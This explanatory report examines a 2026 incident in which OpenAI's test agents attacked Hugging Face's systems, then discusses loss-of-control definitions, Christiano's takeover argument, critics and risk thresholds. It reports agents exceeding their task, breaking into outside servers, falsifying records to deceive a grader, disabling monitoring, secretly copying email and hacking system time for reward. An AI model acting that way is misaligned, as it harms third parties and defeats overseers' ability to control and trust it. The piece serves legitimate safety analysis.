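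OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score, and neither suggests that they were trying to harm Hugging Face. But the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) show that they recognised the attack as outside their task. METR also found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some of those records, in small-scale trials of a technique for deceiving the scorer. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about such tampering was about the automated scorer and never about people.

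The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR had AI agents do much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, which is an unusual weakness in METR's evidence. METR caught several errors in the agents' work. It did not catch them lying, but could not rule that out.

### How it ended

Most of the attackers stopped running without anyone deliberately shutting them down. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. The next day Hugging Face locked out the rest. Some of them noticed that their credentials had stopped working and wrote in their reasoning that they would wait.

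By then the agents had copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access to several of its server clusters. Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other models or applications, according to a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Booth calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited.

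OpenAI's own systems took longer to secure. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype, but on 29 July it had to shut down another version from the same model family.

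### The same incident under different definitions

| Definition | Loss of control? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably yes | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents broke their operator's rules |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 and 2026 | No | People regained control, at no known extreme cost |
| Apollo's classification | No, a Deviation | No known loss near $1.4 billion |
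| California's harm threshold | No | No known deaths or injuries, and no known damage above $1 billion |

Under the EU wording, OpenAI failed most clearly in directing the agents. ExploitGym's instructions told each agent to use only the assigned weakness, but hundreds did something else. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI lost the ability to shut them down. It stopped the tests soon after it began to investigate, but from 11 to 19 July it did not know there was an attack to stop. The wording requires the loss of only one ability, so the failure to direct the agents is enough. It remains uncertain whether the incident was large enough to count as a systemic risk under the Code. The case for that is stronger than for the deleted database, since this incident involved hundreds of agents and reached other companies' systems.

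Under the Safety Report's definition, whether this was loss of control depends on how hard it was to regain control. For at least two days the agents operated outside anyone's control, which satisfies half of the definition. But throughout that time OpenAI could have regained control by switching off the computers on which the agents ran, and when it finally acted, the agents did not prevent it. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research systems and give up a model, which must have been expensive, but was hardly "extremely costly" compared with the disasters the definition is meant to cover.

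A plain "no" would overstate how secure the recovery was. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the package service and wiped the first message board, but within two days new agents had built others. OpenAI reports that some of these agents had been in training during the weeks the first board was in use, so wiping it did not remove the habit of looking for one. Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting containment too early therefore applies to habits learned in training as well as to hidden copies of an AI.

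The known damage is far below the threshold on Apollo's scale. That low grade is a reasonable measure of harm, but it doesn't account for the week in which OpenAI was unaware of the attack. The harm could have been much greater if the agents had spent that week inside a hospital's systems.

California's law on frontier AI also defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The attorney general therefore relied on older, more general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. His complaint still refers to OpenAI's "loss of control", but in an everyday sense that doesn't require a catastrophe. No court had ruled on the allegations as of mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

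Some of the disagreement is about who lost control, and of what. Stuart Russell said at a conference in November that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to the agents, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That was true for a time, and Hugging Face also lost control of servers it owned. Chin and colleagues would count both as loss of control, because they hold that control always belongs to a particular person or group. The Safety Report counts only cases where nobody controls the AI system.

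### More than 80 other cases

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. SGGP, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK cautions that the cases are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one, in June 2026, OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information. The Hugging Face attack was the most severe case OpenAI had found by September, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

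Other developers' models have done similar things. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. It also cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. These cases make it hard to blame the problem on one company's prototype, but they also come from hacking tests, in which developers ask models to break into things and often switch off the safeguards that would stop them.

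OpenAI later disclosed two incidents that did not involve a breakout from a hacking test. According to the complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. On 18 November, it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as suggesting that the behaviour may stem from training models to resist prompt injections (hidden instructions that outsiders plant in material an agent reads).

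### Warning shot or badly isolated test

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). One of the outside investigators warned, in the subtitle of a personal post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that this warning shot "might be the last one we get". On this reading, the attack is a small version of a catastrophe. Agents that nobody had told to cooperate organised themselves within hours, knowingly went beyond their task, and worked on ways to falsify the record. More capable agents with access to something more dangerous could do the same, and people might not get a second chance.

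The evidence from training supports part of this. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype, it found that the model increasingly probed its surroundings beyond what the task allowed. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious. Training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour. One agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no tool for doing so. It took over the computer it was running on, changed the time and earned its reward. The tendency to get around restrictions was therefore present before any agent saw ExploitGym.

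The attorney general's complaint gives the opposite reading, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws and without proper oversight. The missed alerts in May and June, the impossible tasks and the missing safeguards support this reading. OpenAI's follow-up experiments also support it. With the instructions and software that customers get in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it has the most to gain from them.

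The state's case is stronger if the attack was a foreseeable failure, while OpenAI benefits if the public sees it as a problem that every developer shares. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out. But their positions overlap. The state accepts in its complaint that OpenAI's models behave unpredictably and often deceptively, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

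Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them joined an attack they recognised as out of bounds. So there was misalignment as well as bad security. The case that this misalignment was of the catastrophic kind is much weaker. The agents were pursuing a test score, their deception was aimed at a grading program, and at least some of them waited when they lost access. This behaviour does not show that they would have fought people for control.

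One source of better evidence would be a controlled repeat of the test, with proper isolation, in which some agents get solvable tasks and others get impossible ones. If the bad behaviour disappeared when the tasks were solvable and the usual instructions were in place, the case that a bad test caused it would be much stronger. METR could not run this comparison on the prototype because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

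Researchers would also need to know how far the agents would go. According to The Decoder, METR's list of questions for an investigation includes whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It had six days at OpenAI, and both questions were outside the agreed scope. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more alarming than the attack itself.

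The most telling evidence would be how agents respond when they know people are trying to stop them. OpenAI did not try to stop the agents during the July attack because it had not noticed the attack. If agents in ordinary use, with the normal safeguards on, worked around a shutdown they could see coming, poor isolation would no longer be enough to explain their behavior. The October finding about disabled monitoring is closer to this than the Hugging Face attack is, since the agents in that finding were already at work inside the company. Disabling a monitor impairs oversight, but it does not by itself show that an agent would resist being switched off.

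## Paul Christiano's warning and the case for a separate risk category

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences. He later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. On the day he joined the board, Christiano (2026) warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

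### The argument in four steps

1. AI systems become able to do all the research that produces better AI systems.
2. Their capabilities then rise very fast, probably to superintelligence.
3. Training agents to earn as much reward as they can gives some of them goals that favour undermining human control.
4. People lose control of a superintelligent system and never regain it, and most of them could die.

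Christiano calls this a "meaningful risk", which is a weaker claim than a prediction. The risk can matter even if some of the steps are unlikely. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. To dismiss the warning, a critic has to show that one step is very improbable, or that several are fairly improbable.

### AI systems doing AI research

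In his statement, Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years.

In November 2026, METR reported on Anthropic's research after examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that people still ran the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with much of the report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

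The first step has not happened yet. How close it is depends on the kind of work. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve well-defined optimisation problems, where the goal is to make code or a training run more efficient. They still fail most complex debugging problems. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model chose better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 models.

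Christiano uses mathematics as his example. In a lecture in Toronto in November, he argued that AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October than the previous decade had seen, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he conceded machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power. The difference matters because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, but the only sure way to find out whether a new training method works on a large model is to train a large model with it. On the other hand, developers have put far more money and effort into automating their own research than anyone has into automating mathematics.

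### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

Full automation would not guarantee the second step, because research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and automated researchers would have to outpace that. Christiano thinks they might, and writes that there could be more algorithmic progress within six months of full automation than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

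In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out what it would take for an acceleration to be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training a model to a given level takes less computing power. Training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019.

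Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency ends up raising the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. If the figure is below 1%, growth slows down unless people keep adding researchers and computers. Cunningham and colleagues turn this condition into a product of three numbers:

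return to research × research gain per capability point × capability points per step of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. Capability here means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That score has risen by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. For the product to exceed 1, the middle number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

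Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the whole product about 0.56. The researchers conclude that the acceleration was not self-sustaining, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

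The same paper lists another estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else in the formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which would mean the loop already sustains itself. Other uncertainties would widen the margin. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also mention OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

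The loop could also stall later. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a million automated researchers might spend their time waiting for chips. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that uses half of a chip's potential can get at most twice as fast. And AI might speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check, producing a "growth spurt" that ends when the other parts become the bottleneck.

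METR's findings at Anthropic came out seven weeks after this paper. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. The result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

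The doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining progress because, under the definition, training compute must stay constant. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the doubling, but compute was still growing. In informal polls cited in the report, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. If the newer model scored no more than four points above the older one, a true doubling of productivity would clear the 15% threshold. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast.

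METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Its index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which probably makes the models look more capable than they are. The larger problem is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to avoid speeding up competitors. Outsiders cannot check whether the second step is under way, and the public evidence shows only that it is plausible.

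### From earning reward to resisting control

The third step starts with agents trained using reinforcement learning. In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) makes the theoretical argument that an agent that maximises its long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward if it can confidently do so, and that complete control requires stopping people from interfering.

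Cohen lists several remedies: pessimism, which makes an agent assume the worst about courses of action it doesn't understand; imitation of people; and myopia, which makes an agent care only about the near future. All of them appear to make the system less capable. A company that adopts them when its competitors don't falls behind, so Cohen expects international coordination to be necessary.

The argument describes an ideal maximiser, which real models may not be. An agent can learn a habit that earned reward in training without wanting reward itself, like the agent that kept going to the spot where a coin used to be. Christiano allows for this by writing of misaligned goals "correlated with reward", which covers both an agent that wants a high score and one that wants something that usually came with a high score.

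The incidents of 2026 support part of the step. OpenAI's agents broke rules and attacked another company to pass a test, so training for reward can produce agents that treat restrictions as obstacles. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces and reprints a lecture series in which Christiano argues that the July attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He says it lacked two escalations, since the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

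Those omissions are large because the third step has to explain resistance to people. Christiano answers that things are heading in a bad direction and that none of the known remedies is reliable yet. When developers penalise cheating, for example, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. This supports "can favour undermining control" quite well, but "will try to take over" only weakly.

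### Whether control would come back

No evidence from 2025 or 2026 bears directly on the last step, because people have regained control every time. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Their evidence predates the July attack, though even the agents in that attack could not have survived a shutdown.

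Christiano's case is therefore about future systems. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. In his second lecture he considers the advantages such systems might have in hacking, persuasion, robots and drones, and new weapons. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he told reporters in October that the harm so far has been "very small-scale", but that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might be irreversible.

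Dependence on AI would make recovery harder. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Christiano said the most likely way for AI to kill people would be to turn on them after they had "deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere," rather than through a sudden attack by one new system. By then, switching everything off might itself be a disaster.

He also doubts that a developer could stop in time and stay stopped, because security is weak. If a company paused because its model was dangerous, someone could steal the model or the methods behind it and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) describes a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in which Christiano said that fixing this would take months, possibly 6 to 12. He thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until then, and he admits that few people agree.

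Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many readers reject the argument at this step. He accepts it himself but lists other ways an incident could end. An AI that had seized control of its own grading might collect its reward and stop there. It might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice before the damage became permanent. Christiano's argument requires all of these to fail at least once in a system powerful enough to win. How likely that is depends on how far ahead of people the system would be, which leads back to the second step.

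### What separates loss of control from misuse and accidents

Companies and governments already have methods for dealing with misuse and with accidents. The argument for treating loss of control as a separate category is that both sets of methods can fail against it.

Customer screening and the other defences against misuse are meant to identify people with bad intentions, but if the harm begins with the AI system, there is no such person to identify.

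Accident prevention relies heavily on independent checks. If two inspectors each miss one fault in a hundred and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about one in ten thousand. If the second inspector is a copy of the first, both may miss the same one in a hundred. AI models run as thousands of copies with identical weights, so every copy has the same flaws. Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI, which makes shared flaws more dangerous.

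Testing is another weak point. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaved well only during tests would pass them. Load tests on bridges don't have this problem, because a bridge behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

The danger also does not depend on releasing a product, whereas most safety rules for consumer goods apply when something reaches the market. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. METR learned of three that the company had finished training between July and October 2026 and used internally. If AI research becomes automated, it will happen first on the developer's own computers, with access to its code, so a policy that only sets conditions for release would take effect too late.

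Finally, recovery may be impossible. Aviation became safe because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers corrected the fault. That method works only if people survive the failure and can still change the design.

Each of these features also occurs elsewhere. One faulty software update can crash millions of computers at once. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. An engineered pandemic would be misuse, and nobody could recall it. Loss of control combines these features, and as a result the source of the harm may respond to countermeasures. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a kind of malfunction, which is compatible with this description. The label matters less than whether a developer has safeguards for its own internal systems, which measures against misuse will not provide.

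### A state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that a danger would remain even if alignment were solved. They say society enters a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could acquire, the means to cause a Bounded or Strict loss of control. After that, only a catalyst is needed, which could be either misalignment or a malfunction in a system whose goals are exactly what its developers intended.

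This gets worse over time. Even a perfectly aligned AI managing a power grid can have a bug, receive corrupted data or interact badly with another system. If the chance of a catastrophic malfunction were 1% a year (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 40%. Stix and colleagues think competition and the usefulness of AI will push society into this state unless someone acts to prevent it.

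They therefore put less weight on changing what goes on inside a model and more on limiting where people deploy it, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A developer can set these limits today without first solving any research problem. If society becomes vulnerable anyway, they think people will have to work permanently to keep a catalyst from setting off a disaster, because they see no final solution.

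The argument gives another reason for precaution but weakens the case for a separate risk category. Christiano fears a system that works against the people trying to repair it. A malfunction in an aligned system would be an accident, and the system would not hide or resist repair. People would therefore have a much better chance of regaining control, and an outcome in Apollo's Bounded class seems more likely than a Strict one. Such malfunctions would be a reason to apply ordinary safety engineering to AI more rigorously.

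### The critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. A new method has to become a product, and organisations have to adopt it and change how they work. This takes longest in dangerous fields, because regulators and customers demand proof of reliability.

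Their strongest objection is to the assumption that a capable AI system will also be powerful. A system can be brilliant at research and still control nothing unless people give it access to money, machines or institutions. They doubt that anyone would trust a system with high-stakes decisions before it had proved itself on less important ones. They also argue that alignment is only one defence, because companies can use audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the old security rule that every program gets only the access it needs. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and argue that drastic measures against it, such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies, would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

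The slow spread of AI through the economy supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This is evidence against the view that superhuman benchmark scores will change the world within months.

It is a weaker answer to Christiano, because his second step happens inside AI companies, which have adopted AI faster than anyone, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not delay it. The July attack also showed that a company with every reason to be careful can give highly capable agents a poorly isolated environment and then miss the alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that those failures were ordinary and have ordinary remedies. The two sides disagree about whether those remedies would still work against a system much better at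 hacking than the people who set them up. Christiano thinks such a gap in ability could open within a year or two, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, since defenders will have AI too.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, disputes an earlier step in the argument. He has long held that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the physical world and plan poorly. If he is right, automated research by such models would stall. He also rejects the idea that intelligent systems naturally want to dominate.

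Recent results count against the strong form of LeCun's first claim. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano as saying that the share of roughly 10-hour freelance jobs that AI systems could complete acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year. These results do not rule out a weaker form. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate in "narrow" tasks with checkable answers than in "broad" ones that require judgement or learning in unfamiliar settings. A narrow acceleration could transform programming and mathematics but leave AI poor at politics or war. It might not stay narrow, though, because a system that excels at improving algorithms could discover one that learns broadly. LeCun's second claim does not address the third step, which depends on training for reward and does not require a natural urge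 to dominate.

The psychologist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models, which he regards as unreliable on anything unlike their training data. He is still concerned about control, and in 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. An unreliable agent with wide access is also dangerous, though the danger is more like an accident than a takeover.

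Other objections are about Christiano himself. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, finds his warning hard to reconcile with his seat on the board of a company that builds such systems. Infobae reports the news site Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps AI safety groups raise money, and its judgement that it would be cynical to stop at that explanation. Motives are a reason to check someone's evidence carefully, but they do not determine whether any of the four steps is true.

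### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers expect people to lose control without any AI takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, whom they have to keep reasonably content. As AI does more of this work, institutions lose a practical reason to act on what people want.

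No AI has to disobey for this to happen, and the result could be as permanent as a takeover. Companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do, and governments rely on AI because the alternative is slower. The losses also reinforce one another, because people with less economic power have less political influence and so find it harder to pass laws that would protect their economic position.

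If this is the main danger, the four steps are the wrong ones to watch, because it requires neither rapid self-improvement nor an agent that seeks power. Tests of individual models would find nothing, since every model might be doing what its owner asked. A company could follow its safety framework perfectly and still contribute to the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues agree with Christiano about how much is at stake, but disagree about whether controlling each AI system would be enough.

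The two dangers are compatible, and Christiano described both in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In the first part, society gradually loses its ability to steer as it optimises for what it can measure. In the second, influence-seeking AI systems fail together in a sudden breakdown. The slow process could make the sudden one more likely, because a society that depends on AI for everything would struggle to shut it down. The difference in speed still matters in practice, because voters and courts have some time to respond to a decline over decades but almost none to respond to an intelligence explosion over six months.

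### How likely experts think it is

Christiano has given several estimates, and they measure different things. In a September statement, he put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. By November, he described the one-year risk as closer to 10%.

| Source and date | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
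| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover if developers build AI as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano, November 2026, as quoted by Wilkins | Death, enslavement or collateral damage from misaligned AI within one year | "maybe 20 percent" |

The 20% figure is the broadest because it includes harm from AI that fails to take over. The coin-flip estimate assumes a race without precautions, which Christiano does not expect. He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow down. The 10% figure does not depend on that condition, so dividing it by the one-in-three figure does not give his view of the last two steps.

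Christiano changed his estimates because of two developments, the surge in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. He told his Toronto audience that over two months he had raised his odds of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he had little confidence in. That change alone is too small to explain a rise from 4% to 10%. Either he also came to expect the acceleration sooner, or the numbers are imprecise. He says that he has no quantitative model behind them and that any figure expresses a subjective opinion.

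In an older, broader survey from autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked one random group for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. Another group answered the same question about future AI advances in general, and its median was 5%. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the first figure should not be higher than the second. The wording evidently affected the answers, and a difference of a few points in such surveys means little.

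People with a record of accurate forecasting have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. These figures exclude outcomes in which people survive without control, so they are not directly comparable with Christiano's. Forecasts about the earlier steps are closer to his argument. In a METR pilot study of August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the combined growth rate of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029.

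Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has noticed that people's views on AI risk depend strongly on how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. In an interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, she argued that each side has a story about why the other is systematically wrong. Averaging the two camps' risk estimates hides this division. People who expect AI to spread like electricity will assign a tiny probability to a takeover next year, unlike those who expect an intelligence explosion.

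Christiano is firmly in the second group. He told his audience in the Toronto lecture hall that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, whereas many safety policies treat loss of control as a tail risk, improbable but too severe to ignore.

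## Acceptable risk in the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and California law

Acceptable risk is the level of risk, after safeguards, at which a developer or regulator allows work to proceed. No regulator would license a power station with a 10% chance of catastrophe in its first year, but the remaining risk is rarely zero, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. For advanced AI, developers mostly make that decision.

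### How a risk comes to be acceptable

The simplest way to compare risks is to multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. A 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of one that kills a million both come to one expected death a year. Few people would treat the two alike, because the larger disaster would overwhelm the hospitals, rescuers and institutions that normally limit the damage. Safety engineers therefore often use a matrix, with probability on one axis and severity on the other, and require much lower probabilities for the worst outcomes.

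How much risk is acceptable also depends on who bears the harm. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the highest risk of death it would normally tolerate at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards anything below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A catastrophic loss of control would fall largely on people who had no say in building the system and may never have used it, so by this reasoning the limit for the public is the relevant one.

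Under US and European aviation guidance, an equipment failure that would probably destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from the accident record. Airliners used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

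AI policies usually set thresholds rather than failure rates. In aviation and nuclear power, the regulator sets the limit and the company has to show that it stays within it. The arrangements for AI mostly leave both tasks to the company.

### The promise companies made in Seoul

The 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 included OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics, the South Korean firm Naver and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. According to a UK government press release, each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it measured risks and when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If safeguards could not keep a risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

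Each company decides for itself what risk is intolerable, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The companies agreed to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The promise covers development as well as release, so it applies even to a model that a company uses only internally, which is where Christiano expects the danger to start. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards work, so it can keep the promise whatever it builds if it sets the threshold high enough.

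Some companies left part of the Seoul promise out of their policies. Naver and xAI both signed, but the policies METR compared included no conditions under which either would halt development. Either company might still stop work on a dangerous model, but outsiders could not tell in advance what would make it do so.

### The EU Code, step by step

The EU's AI Act, unlike the Seoul commitments, is binding law. It puts special duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to fulfilling those duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's Safety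 and Security chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

A company that signs the chapter begins by identifying risks. It has to look for any systemic risk its model might pose, and it must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
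- loss of control, in the EU's broad sense
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The chapter lists possible causes of loss of control, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the AI's goals, and AI that creates or improves other AI without human involvement.

The company then writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

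The company then sets its own risk tiers. It must define them by model capabilities, and it may add measures of propensity or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached so far. The company must use tiers for the four listed risks, which include loss of control, but it may use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable.

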